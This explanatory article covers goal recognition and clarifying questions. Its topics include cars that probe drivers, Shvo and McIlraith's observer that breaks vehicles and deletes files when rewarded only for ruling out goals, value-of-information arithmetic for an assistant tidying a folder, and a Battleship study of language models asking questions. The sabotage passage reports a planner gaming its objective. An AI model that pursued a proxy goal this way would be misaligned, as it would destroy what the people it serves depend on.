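Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the other driver being attentive or distracted, and edges towards that driver's lane. If an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.3, the car's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.70 bits on average. If the car stays in its own lane, either kind of driver carries on as before, and the uncertainty stays at 1 bit.

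Sadigh and colleagues predicted drivers' reactions using a model of driving learned from demonstrations in a simulator. To represent a distracted driver, they reduced the importance of avoiding collisions in the model. The car probed drivers by edging into their lane, braking in front of them, or inching into an intersection. In all three simulated scenarios, probing made the car's belief about the driver more accurate, and without probing the car sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one. Because the simulated drivers followed exactly the model that the car used to predict them, the researchers also ran a study with real people, some of whom they distracted with mobile phones. They again report significantly better estimates from probing. They left the question of whether people would accept being probed in this way to further work.

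Braking in front of someone who may be looking at a phone is dangerous, and the 2016 formula only weighs safety as one term against information. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) has the car probe during a lane merge to find out whether the other driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It limits the probing's conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. If the car's model of the risk is right, this limit rules out dangerous probes, however informative they would be.

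### Ruling out a goal by making it impossible

A probe that delays a driver, or a barrier that forces someone to take a longer route, obstructs the goal it is meant to reveal. A planning program rewarded only for shortening the list of possible goals is not penalized for this. Shvo and McIlraith showed how severe the obstruction can be by giving their observer some destructive actions. It could change locks and steal keys in the grid domain, shut down servers and delete files in intrusion detection, and break vehicles in logistics.

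Without a constraint, the planner chose sabotage wherever it could. An observer looking for a landmark may go to the right place and find nothing, but breaking the only truck that could deliver a package always makes the delivery impossible. The program drops any goal for which no plan exists, so sabotage is guaranteed to shorten the list. Shvo and McIlraith designed the actions to count as eliminating goals, and they report no figures for this test. It shows a flaw in the objective but doesn't measure how often the flaw would matter in practice.

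The resulting "recognition" is false, because making a goal unachievable doesn't show that the actor never wanted it. An intruder may still want the data on a server that the observer has shut down. The observer could also make the opposite mistake and achieve a possible goal for the actor. In the example of the fleeing attacker, Shvo and McIlraith warn against a plan that commandeers a helicopter and flies the attacker to the airport. The police would still not know where the attacker had been trying to go.

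Their remedy, the non-intervention constraint, removes any observer action that affects a landmark, so that every plan for every candidate goal is preserved. They admit that this is "maximally prohibitive to the observer", though it disturbs the actor as little as possible. The constraint rules out help as well as sabotage. For example, if the office worker can reach the archive only once someone has unlocked it, the unlocked door is a landmark, so the observer may not unlock it.

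The constraint also forbids the airport barrier, which removes ten of the shortest routes to each gate. Keren, Gall and their colleagues use a looser rule, which allows the barrier because it makes neither gate farther away. The looser rule seems the better compromise when the list of goals is complete and the actor cares only about distance. But suppose there is also a café four steps straight ahead of the entrance, and the barrier lengthens that walk to six steps. If the café isn't on the list, the rule still allows the barrier, and the observer would misread a café customer's first step to the side as proof that they were heading for a gate.

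### When the actor notices

A passenger can respond to a barrier without knowing why it is there, but a provocation works only if the actor notices it. From then on, the actor is responding to the observer as well as pursuing its goal.

The actor's behaviour may change in ways that the observer's model doesn't include. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's state stays the same throughout the encounter, but a car edging into the lane may startle a distracted driver into paying attention. If the driver then brakes, the car will conclude that the driver is attentive, which became true only because of the probe. Repeated probing could also teach drivers to expect it. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), another simulation study in which probing outperformed passive learning, also uses a fixed model of the human and suggests relaxing that assumption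 so that the car could learn how people adapt. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a similar concern about the person inside the car. A vehicle that explains manoeuvres and prepares the driver to take over shapes the behaviour from which it infers the driver's state, so findings from less interactive vehicles may not apply to it.

An opponent may hide its goal. *La reconnaissance de plan des adversaires* (Bisson, 2012), a thesis that develops the provocation method further, describes adversaries who deceive, cause confusion and withhold information, but leaves deceptive behaviour largely to future work. Suppose an opponent that means to defend pulls its troops back after a feint with probability 0.9, while one that means to attack does so with probability 0.1. An observer that starts from equal odds and sees the troops pull back will be 90% confident that the opponent means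 to defend. If attackers have learned to fake the retreat nine times out of ten, the correct figure is 50%. The observer has then learned nothing about the goal, is overconfident, and has revealed that it is watching.

Provoking the actor may also change its goal. Lorthioir and Inoue (2020), in *Design Adaptive AI for RTS Game by Learning Player's Build Order*, note that people playing digital games abandon goals with little warning and take up new ones because of recent events, which can include a provocation. A player who was building up an economy may respond to a raid by preparing for war, and an observer that assumes a fixed goal will conclude that war was the plan all along. More observation won't correct this mistake, because everything the player does later fits the new goal. To detect the change, the observer would need a model in which its own actions can alter the goal, and none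 of the methods described here includes one. If the actor is willing to cooperate, the observer can avoid much of this problem by asking.

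## What is the answer to a question worth?

Even a cooperative actor has other things to do, so an observer has to choose which questions are worth asking. An answer helps only if it could change what the observer does next, so the question that removes the most uncertainty about the goal is not always the best one to ask.

Suppose the assistant told to "Clean up the project folder" has worked out most of the job and has two decisions left. It can sort the files by topic or by date, and the principal is equally likely to want either. It can also delete the old drafts or keep them, and the principal wants them deleted with probability 0.8. The two preferences are independent. Choosing the wrong order would cause the principal 1 unit of trouble, deleting drafts the principal wanted to keep would cause 20, and keeping drafts the principal wanted deleted would cause 2.

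If the assistant acts without asking, it can pick either order, with an expected loss of 0.5. Deleting the drafts has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4, while keeping them has an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The assistant should therefore keep the drafts, even though the principal probably wants them deleted. Its total expected loss is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1.

### The best action before and after the answer

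The value of information is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966, and apply it to AI assistants that must decide whether to ask. The calculation starts with the value of acting on a belief b:

V(b) = max Σ b(g) × U(g, a)

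U(g, a) is the value of taking action a when the true goal is g, with costs counted as negative values. The sum runs over the goals, and the maximum is over the actions. The value of a question q is then

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after answer y.

For the drafts, the assistant's best choice now has an expected value of −1.6. If the principal answers truthfully, the assistant makes the right choice either way and the expected loss falls to zero, so the answer is worth 1.6. By the same calculation, the answer about the order is worth 0.5.

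Expected information gain leaves out the consequences. In 1956, Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Shannon's work on communication to measure how much an experiment is expected to reveal. Applied to a question, the measure is

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y | q) × H(b_y)

where H is entropy. A truthful answer leaves no uncertainty about the point in question, so the gain is 1 bit for the order and 0.72 bits for the drafts. Suppose each question costs the principal 0.6 in time and attention.

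| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by topic or by date? | 1 bit | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Delete the old drafts? | 0.72 bits | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The assistant should ask only about the drafts. This lowers the total expected cost, including the cost of the question, from 2.1 to 1.1, while asking both questions would lower it to 1.2. If the assistant could ask only one question and chose it by information gain, it would ask about the order. The total would then be 2.2, which is worse for the principal than asking nothing.

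The same reasoning applies to evidence that the assistant finds for itself. Deleting the drafts is better only when the probability that the principal wants them deleted exceeds 20/22, or about 0.91. If a note in the folder raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the assistant still keeps the drafts, so the note by itself is worth nothing for this decision. If the note raises it to 0.98, the expected loss is 0.4 from deleting and 1.96 from keeping, so the note is worth 1.56. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that in any choice between two actions, news has value only if it moves the belief past the point where the best action changes.

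### When the answer may be wrong

An answer that is certain to be right is perfect information. Most answers are imperfect, because people misread questions or forget what is in their folders. If the principal's answer about the drafts is right 95% of the time, the assistant deletes drafts the principal needs with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and keeps drafts the principal doesn't want with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The remaining expected loss is 0.01 × 20 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.28, so the answer is worth 1.32 instead of 1.6.

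| How often the answer is right | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 bits | 1.60 |
| 95% | 0.49 bits | 1.32 |
| 80% | 0.18 bits | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.08 bits | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.6 for asking, the question is worth asking only if the answer is right more than about 82% of the time. An answer that is right 70% of the time is still informative, but even "delete them" raises the probability that the principal wants the drafts deleted to only 0.90, so the assistant would keep them whatever the principal said.

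The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what any real source can be worth. Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) applies this limit to a company choosing what to investigate before it bids for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 27/96, or about 0.28.

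Suppose a clairvoyant offers to reveal one of the two numbers. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96, so it shouldn't hire cost accountants unless they charge considerably less than that. Knowing the lowest rival bid would raise the expected profit by 27/96, which doubles it. The rival bid's range is twice as wide as the cost's, so learning the bid to the same precision provides only 1 more bit of information. It's worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just below its rival, or stay out if the price is too low.

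### Why a free answer does no harm on average

Apart from the burden of asking, an answer can't lower the expected value for a single decision maker with a correct model. To see why, let p be the probability that the principal wants the drafts deleted. The expected value is −2p for keeping them and −20(1 − p) for deleting them, and both are straight lines in p. The assistant always takes the better action, so its expected value, V, is the higher of the two lines at each p. V falls from 0 at p = 0 to about −1.8 at p = 0.91, then rises back to 0 at p = 1.

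The higher of two straight lines is a convex function, meaning that a line segment joining any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. This also holds with more actions and goals, because each action's expected value is still linear in the belief.

The proof also needs the fact that the beliefs after the possible answers average out to the present belief. With a truthful answer about the drafts, p goes to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2, and the average is 0.8. Convexity then gives

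Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) ≥ V(Σ P(y | q) × b_y) = V(b)

The left side is the expected value after the answer, and the right side is the value of acting now, so VoI can't be negative. In the example, at p = 0.8, the segment joining the two ends of the graph is at 0 and the graph is at −1.6, so the answer is worth 1.6. Intuitively, an observer can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. If that action is still the best after every possible answer, VoI is zero.

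Asking a question can do harm if the assistant's model of how people answer is wrong. Suppose the principal is busy and says yes to whatever the assistant proposes, but the assistant takes each answer as truthful. It asks whether to delete the drafts, hears yes and deletes them, for an expected loss of 4. Without asking, it would have kept them, for an expected loss of 1.6. The assistant calculated that the question was worth 1.6, but asking it left the principal 2.4 worse off on average, before counting the interruption. The proof is about averages under the observer's own belief, so it doesn't guarantee that asking helps when that belief is wrong.

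The proof also assumes that the observer can still do everything it could have done before asking. If the assistant has to free up disk space before tonight's backup and the principal doesn't reply until tomorrow, waiting for the answer removes the option of freeing the space in time. A question can also change the goal, as a provocation can. A principal who had forgotten about the drafts may decide, when asked, to read them first.

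Other people can also respond to what the observer knows. Howard's company profits from knowing the rival bid because that bid stays fixed. If the rivals found out that the company knew, they could change their bids, and the company might end up worse off than if it had learned nothing. Finally, the proof covers only free answers. The answer about the order has a positive value, but that value is less than its cost of 0.6.

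### Two answers that are worthless alone

In Dong and colleagues' procedure, the agent scores each candidate question by its value minus a penalty for asking it. The agent asks the question with the highest positive score, or acts if no score is positive. This rule is myopic because it values each question as if it were the last one before acting. That keeps the calculation manageable, but the agent can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

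Suppose the folder also contains a report, and the assistant has to decide whether to rewrite it. The report needs rewriting only if the reader it is now meant for differs from the reader its author had in mind. Each reader is equally likely to be an engineer or a manager, independently of the other. The right decision is worth 10 and the wrong one 0.

The probability that the readers differ is 0.5, so the assistant can expect 5 whether it rewrites the report or leaves it alone. If it learns that the intended reader is a manager, the author may still have written for either kind of reader, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the expected value at 5. Learning only whom the author had in mind doesn't help either, so each fact alone is worth nothing. With both facts, the assistant always decides correctly and gets 10, so the two together are worth 5.

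Asking both questions would leave 8.8 after subtracting 0.6 for each. A myopic rule gives each question a net value of −0.6, so the assistant asks neither and gets 5. It could consider questions in pairs, but 20 candidate questions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, each with its own combinations of answers. A better-worded question may avoid the problem. "Is the report still for the same kind of reader?" is worth 5 by itself, or 4.4 after subtracting the 0.6 for asking.

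Howard's bidding problem shows a milder form of the same effect. Knowing both the company's cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96. If the company knows only the rival bid, it may still win a contract and lose money on it. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid such losses, but it may bid too high and miss a profitable contract, or bid lower than it needed to. With both numbers, it can win every profitable contract at just below the rival's price and avoid the unprofitable ones.

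A myopic rule can also give a good question and a poor one the same value. One of Dong and colleagues' tests is a guessing game with 100 animals, in which a correct guess is worth 1. Suppose all the animals are equally likely. "Is it a zebra?" gets a yes with probability 0.01, after which the guess is certain to be right. Otherwise, 99 animals remain. The question therefore raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A question that splits the animals into two groups of 50 also raises it to 2 in 100, so a myopic rule values both questions at 0.01. But anyone who can ask again should prefer the even split, which has the higher information gain, at 1 bit compared with 0.08 bits for the zebra question.

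### Information gain or decision value

The guessing game is a good argument for information gain. When a long series of questions lies ahead, choosing the question with the highest gain can substitute for planning the whole series and takes less computation.

Information gain also requires no utilities. Lindley developed the measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The numbers 1, 2 and 20 in the folder example are assumptions, and an assistant that has just met its principal may have little basis for choosing such numbers. It may not even know which decisions the answer will affect. Learning that a principal prefers files sorted by topic, for example, may help with later folders too. If the answer settles the order for just two folders, it is worth 1.0 in total, which is enough to justify asking.

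Frankel and Kamenica give this view some formal support. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem, and they show that entropy is valid in this sense. In the corresponding problem, the observer states a probability for each goal and scores log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best policy is to report its actual belief, for an expected score of −H(b). If it knew the truth, it would score 0, so learning the truth is worth exactly H(b). The sum of squared probabilities that Zhang and colleagues used to score a moving observer's belief corresponds to a similar problem with a quadratic score.

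Some plausible measures fail the test, including the distance that a belief moves. Suppose an observer at 50/50 gets a clue that moves the probability of one goal to 0.8 or 0.2, a change of 0.3. Learning the truth then moves it by another 0.32 on average, for a total of 0.62. If the observer learns the truth first, the probability moves by 0.5 and the clue adds nothing. An observer rewarded for moving its belief would therefore get more reward by asking for hints before the answer, although it ends up knowing the same thing. Entropy falls by a total of 1 bit in either order. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, saw no general agreement on which measures of information are valid, and proposed minimum requirements.

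However, a measure that is right for one decision problem can be wrong for another. The logarithmic score depends only on the probabilities, so it does not reflect that losing a draft is worse than sorting a folder badly. Howard objected to using Shannon's measure outside communication because losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper would carry the same information if they were equally probable.

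Dong and colleagues' tests include a similar contrast, between the animal game and a version in which the assistant must identify one of 15 diseases and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. If all the diseases are equally likely, a first question that splits them into groups of eight and seven raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 1/15 to 2/15, which is worth 0.67. Splitting the animals in half is worth 0.01, although both questions yield about 1 bit of information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that information gain can favour questions that are irrelevant to the task.

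That last problem also weakens the claim that information gain requires no utilities. If the assistant's hypothesis set distinguished eight equally likely favourite colours for the folder icon, asking about the colour would yield 3 bits, more than the other two questions combined. Leaving the colours out of the set requires judging that they don't matter, which is a judgement about utility.

Rough utilities are often enough, too. If the principal answers truthfully, the question about the drafts is worth 1.6 whether the loss from deleting them by mistake is 8, 20 or 2,000, because in each case the assistant would keep them if it didn't ask. The value depends on the smaller loss from keeping drafts that the principal doesn't want. If that loss were 0.5 instead of 2, the answer would be worth 0.4 and the assistant shouldn't ask.

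Decision value and information gain can't conflict when one answer contains everything that another would reveal, because the fuller answer is worth at least as much in every decision and yields at least as much information. Frankel and Kamenica credit Blackwell with a way of comparing sources of information that doesn't depend on a prior or a particular decision. But the questions about the order and the drafts concern different things, so neither answer contains the other, and the observer needs some idea of the stakes to choose between them. Decision value is the better criterion when the observer can estimate the stakes even roughly. Information gain is more useful when the observer doesn't know how an answer will be used later, or can't plan a long series of questions in full.

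### Learning the value from past questions

An observer can also estimate the values from examples of questions that people have asked. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) was an early attempt at this, using posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. In the paper's example, someone asks for help with a setting in the Ubuntu operating system. It is useful to ask which version they have. A question about the make of their wifi card would be easy to answer but probably irrelevant. Asking whether they have one particular version on one particular kind of processor would probably get a "no", which rules out very little.

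For each post, the program finds the ten most similar posts in the data, a set that includes the post itself. It takes the questions that readers asked about them as candidates, and the authors' replies as possible answers. One neural network estimates how likely each answer is, and another estimates how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. The score of a question is

Σ P(answer | post, question) × U(post + answer)

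Rao and Daumé call this score the expected value of perfect information. Unlike the value of information defined above, it doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. The missing term is the same for every question, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, but without it the score can't show whether any question is worth asking.

The program was trained on most of a set of 77,097 posts, each with a question and an answer. The second network learned to distinguish a post's own question and answer from nine pairs from similar posts. The network's estimate of usefulness therefore reflects what people tended to ask and answer, not whether the answer led to a solution.

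Ten experts then judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts per post. The program's first choice matched at least one expert's pick for the best question in 27.7% of cases. The figure was 25.2% for a neural network that had the same inputs but did not separately estimate answers and usefulness, and 17.5% for random choice. The candidates included the question a reader had actually asked. When Rao and Daumé removed it, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the formula.

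The experts rarely agreed on the single best question, but for about 85% of the posts, both accepted more than two of the ten candidates as reasonable. Asking one of several good questions may therefore be a more realistic aim than finding the best one.

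## How many questions does a large set of goals require?

A poor question wastes little of the person's effort when there are only four possible goals, but it can waste nearly all of it when there are hundreds. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word the person was spelling, but they could not ask questions. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. Suppose instead that an observer can ask the person stacking the blocks yes-or-no questions, that the person answers truthfully, and that 800 words are equally likely.

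One question has two possible answers, two questions have four possible sequences of answers, and k questions have 2ᵏ. Each word needs a sequence of its own, or the observer couldn't tell it from another word. For N goals, this means

2ᵏ ≥ N, or k ≥ log₂ N

Nine yes-or-no questions allow only 512 sequences of answers, too few to distinguish 800 words, but ten allow 1,024. Ten questions are enough if each splits the remaining words as evenly as possible, because the number left then falls from 800 to at most 400, 200, 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. The average number of questions can't be much lower than ten, because the observer starts with log₂ 800 = 9.64 bits of uncertainty and each answer removes at most 1 bit on average.

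If each question can name only one word, such as "Is it 'take'?", the observer needs about 400 questions on average. The first question has an expected information gain of only 0.014 bits. If eight common words share half of the probability and the other 792 share the rest, the entropy falls to 7.3 bits, but an observer who knows this and asks about the common words first still needs about 204 questions on average.

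### When some answers are wrong

An observer that drops half of the words after each answer can't recover from a mistake. If every answer is right 90% of the time, all ten are right with a probability of only 35%. An answer that is wrong with probability ε carries at most

1 − H(ε) bits

where H(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. For ε = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, even if the question splits the words perfectly. Dividing 9.64 by 0.53 gives about 18, so the observer needs at least about 18 questions on average to become practically certain. If it accepts naming the wrong word one time in 20, the minimum is about 17.

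The obvious remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Asking each question three times takes 30 questions and gets all ten majorities right 75% of the time. Asking five times takes 50 and raises this to 92%. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses a more efficient method. After each answer, it raises the weight of the words that agree and lowers the weight of the others, then asks the question that divides the total weight most evenly. Because it never discards a word, a later answer can correct an earlier mistake.

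Both methods assume that mistakes are independent. But someone who misunderstands a question once will probably misunderstand it again, so repeating it will only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

### Why the best order is hard to find

An observer can't always ask about an arbitrary half of the words, because the person has to understand the question, and the understandable questions may split the set unevenly. The observer then needs a tree of questions, with one at the top, a further question for each answer, and so on down to the individual goals. Nowak credits Hyafil and Rivest (1976) with proving that finding the best tree is NP-complete. This holds whether "best" means the fewest questions on average or in the worst case. Every known method for such problems becomes impractically slow on the hardest cases as they get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that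 a fast one exists.

The value of a question depends on which questions can follow it. Suppose the principal with the untidy folder may or may not want duplicates deleted, files renamed and a colleague told, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The assistant can ask about each item separately, or it can ask, "Do you want at least two of the three?" Each of these four questions splits the combinations evenly, so it yields 1 bit.

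Asking about each of the three items takes three questions. If the assistant instead starts with "at least two" and the answer is yes, four combinations remain. Each item, such as deleting duplicates, is in three of them, so no available question splits them evenly. After a no, each item is in only one of the four remaining combinations, so the same problem arises. Starting with "at least two" takes 3.25 questions on average and sometimes four. If a little probability shifts from "all three" to the three pairs, "at least two" becomes the only question that splits the probability exactly in half, so a rule that always takes the most even split would choose it.

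### What a greedy rule can guarantee

That rule is called generalised binary search. It is greedy, but Nowak reports that its tree is at most about log N times as deep as the best one. Several researchers found this result independently.

Nowak's own theorem directly bounds the number of questions, and the bound depends on how the available questions relate to each other. The answer to a question for a given goal is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and two questions count as one if they have the same answer for every goal.

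- Two questions are k-neighbours if at most k goals answer them differently. (A goal and its exact opposite count as one if both are on the list.) The set is k-neighbourly if a chain of k-neighbours connects every question to every other.
- The coherence, c*, measures how one-sided the answers are. For a random mix of questions, take the goal whose average answer is furthest from zero. c* is the smallest value that this distance can have under any mix.

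Suppose the set is k-neighbourly, the answers are truthful, the true goal is on the list, and no two goals give the same answers to every question. Generalised binary search then finds the goal after at most

⌈log N / log(1/λ)⌉ questions, where λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}

The brackets mean rounding up. If the observer can ask whether the word comes before a given point in the dictionary, moving that point past one word changes the answer for that word only, so k = 1. A mix of two trivial questions, one answered yes for every word and one answered no for every word, gives c* = 0. Then λ is 2/3, and the theorem guarantees at most 17 questions for 800 words. The true maximum is 10. The theorem's bound is higher because a question about three remaining words may eliminate only one.

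If each question can ask about only one word, c* is 0.9975 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A better rule for choosing among these questions wouldn't help, since each "no" removes a single word whatever the order. Nowak gives an equivalent problem in which any method needs about N questions unless it can ask about groups of hypotheses, in which case log₂ N are enough.

Nowak proves that, when answers may be wrong, a slightly randomised version of the reweighting method names the wrong goal after n questions with probability at most N(1 − λ)ⁿ. Here λ is a different constant, which depends on c* and the error rate. The proof requires that the set is 1-neighbourly, that errors are independent, and that the method assumes an error rate above the true one but below one half. With dictionary questions and 10% errors, the best setting gives λ = 0.1, and the bound falls below 5% after 92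 questions, more than five times the theoretical minimum of about 17. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the number of questions grows with N than of how many an observer should expect to ask.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, base their guarantee on diminishing returns instead. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected gain from asking question q after the answers ψ. Their theorem has two conditions:

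- Δ(q | ψ) ≥ 0 for every question and every possible set of answers, so asking never lowers the expected value (adaptive monotonicity).
- Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and perhaps more, so a question never becomes more valuable by coming later (adaptive submodularity).

If both conditions hold under the correct prior and asking does not change the answers, a greedy observer with k questions achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best plan with k questions achieves. With twice as many questions as the best plan, the greedy observer achieves at least 86%.

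The probability of the goals that the observer has ruled out is a measure that meets both conditions when the answers are truthful. Suppose the remaining goals that would answer yes have a total prior probability of a, and those that would answer no have a total of b. A yes has probability a/(a + b) and rules out b, while a no has probability b/(a + b) and rules out a. The expected amount ruled out is therefore

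2ab / (a + b)

This is never negative, and it falls whenever a or b falls. Further answers can only reduce a and b, so they can only reduce the question's value.

The best plan for 800 words rules out all but one after ten questions. An observer that only just meets the guarantee would rule out 63% as many, which could leave 295 words. If the observer's estimates of Δ are off by a factor of up to two, perhaps because its prior is wrong, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%. Golovin and Krause also cover an observer that keeps asking until it reaches a fixed target. It needs at most as many questions as the best plan multiplied by a factor that grows with the square of a logarithm.

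The conditions also exclude some ordinary problems. In the example of the report that may need rewriting, learning who the intended reader is became valuable only after another question was answered, which breaks the second condition. Golovin and Krause prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can guarantee a near-optimal result in general without diminishing returns.

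### Finding the right action instead of the goal

An assistant often doesn't need to know the exact goal. Suppose there are 800 equally likely detailed goals for the folder, and each calls for one of four actions: deleting files, archiving them, sorting them into subfolders, or making the folder presentable. If each action suits 200 goals, choosing an action takes 2 bits, so two yes-or-no questions can be enough instead of ten. The assistant could first ask whether any files should leave the folder. If so, it could ask whether to keep a copy, and if not, whether the folder is for someone else.

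This works only if there are questions that separate the actions. "Should I start with the oldest files?" might split the 800 goals in half and still leave 100 goals for each action. The answer would remove one bit of uncertainty about the goal without reducing the uncertainty about which action to take.

Equivalence class edge cutting is a method for choosing the most useful question. It groups goals that call for the same action into one class and draws an edge between every two goals in different classes. Each edge's weight is the product of the two goals' probabilities. When an answer rules out a goal, all edges attached to that goal are cut. The observer asks the question whose answer it expects to cut the most weight. When no edges remain, all the remaining goals call for the same action, so the observer stops asking.

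| After one answer | Goals left | Edges left out of 240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Should any files leave the folder? | 400, in two classes | 40,000 |
| Should I start with the oldest files? | 400, in four classes | 60,000 |

The method picks the question about files leaving the folder, and the next question can cut the remaining 40,000 edges. It also handles the two facts about the report's readers. These make four combinations, two that call for a rewrite and two that don't, which gives four edges. Asking about either reader scores well because it cuts three of them, and the second question cuts the last. Golovin and Krause note that a well-chosen substitute can have diminishing returns when the original objective doesn't, and the weight of the cut edges is one such substitute. But that weight doesn't reflect how bad each mistake would be or whether an answer is worth the interruption.

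Several actions may also be good enough for the same goal. The goals for which an action is acceptable form its decision region, and the observer can stop asking once a single region contains all the remaining goals. If the principal would accept having the old drafts moved to a separate folder, whether they wanted the drafts kept or deleted, the assistant doesn't need to ask which they wanted.

Overlapping regions make it harder to choose questions. Suppose a summary may be for an engineer, a manager or a lawyer. The assistant can write a version that suits any two of them, but not one that suits all three. Every pair of goals shares an acceptable action, so there are no edges to cut, yet the assistant can't stop asking questions. It has to consider groups of three goals as well as pairs. With 800 goals, there are 319,600 pairs and about 85 million groups of three.

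### Asking about a coarse plan

All of these rules choose from a list of questions that somebody has to supply. The questions can come from the structure of the plans. Gall and colleagues describe a 2018 version of Mirsky and colleagues' method for sequential plan recognition. This version represents plans as a grammar, in which a coarse step expands into finer steps and eventually into single actions. The observer asks the actor whether a coarse plan can be refined into the correct one.

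In the chemistry laboratory, for example, the observer could ask whether the student is testing the substances in pairs. A "no" would remove every hypothesis that begins with testing in pairs, whichever pairs it involves and in whatever order, while a "no" to one fully detailed plan would remove only that plan. If 11,000 explanations were equally likely, asking about them one by one would take about 5,500 questions on average, but 14 questions would be enough if each split the set evenly. The more evenly the coarse plans divide the hypotheses, the closer the number of questions comes to 14. A student can also probably recognise "testing in pairs" more easily than an arbitrary half of the list.

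### Questions about hidden ships

A language model can propose questions in ordinary language, and a program can check how well each one splits the possibilities. Grand, Pepe and colleagues tested this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), using a cooperative version of the game Battleship. The questions are about the positions of hidden ships rather than a person's goal, but choosing them poses the same problem.

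Four ships lie on a board of 8 × 8 tiles. One player, the Captain, can't see them and on each turn either shoots at a tile or asks a question. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. There are about a billion (2³⁰) possible boards, so identifying one takes about 30 bits. If answers are right 90% of the time, 15 questions can provide at most 8 bits. Questions alone therefore can't identify the board, and the Captain has to use the answers to aim better.

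The researchers recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs. They also tested three language models as Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. In the aided versions, a program chooses the questions as follows:

1. It keeps a weighted sample of boards that fit the tiles revealed so far.
2. The language model proposes up to ten questions, and each is translated into a short computer program that answers yes or no for any board.
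3. The main program runs each question on the sampled boards and adds up the weights of those that give a yes. This gives p, the probability that the true answer is yes.
4. It scores the question by H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε), where ε = 0.1 is the assumed error rate, and asks the one with the highest score.
5. After the answer, it multiplies the weights of the boards that agree by 0.9 and those of the others by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1.

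If boards with 30% of the weight give a yes, the question scores 0.46 bits. An even split scores the maximum, 0.53 bits, and a question that every board answers the same way scores 0. The program only has to estimate a proportion, so it doesn't need to go through a billion boards. A random sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points.

Two other aids use the same sample. One shoots at the tile most likely to contain a ship. The other decides whether to ask or shoot by comparing the best chance of a hit now with the expected best chance after an answer. It reduces the latter by 5% to account for the delay. If the best chance is 40% now and is expected to be 45% after an answer, the program asks, because 0.95 × 45% is about 43%.

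The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found, and 1 is perfect.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits per question | Questions that reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% |
| Program that only shoots | 0.614 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% |
| … with chosen questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.2% |
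| … with chosen shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.266 | 14.6% |
| … with both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.479 | 0.1% |
| … with all three aids | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.490 | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% |
| … with all three aids | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.513 | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% |
| … with chosen questions and shots | 0.722 | 7.2 | 0.499 | 0% |

People's questions carried about two-thirds of the possible information. Questions from Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, carried less than half when it worked alone, and almost one in five revealed nothing. Scoring ten candidate questions nearly doubled the information per question, but the model's targeting score hardly improved because it still made poor use of the answers when choosing where to aim. Choosing its shots by calculation improved the score far more.

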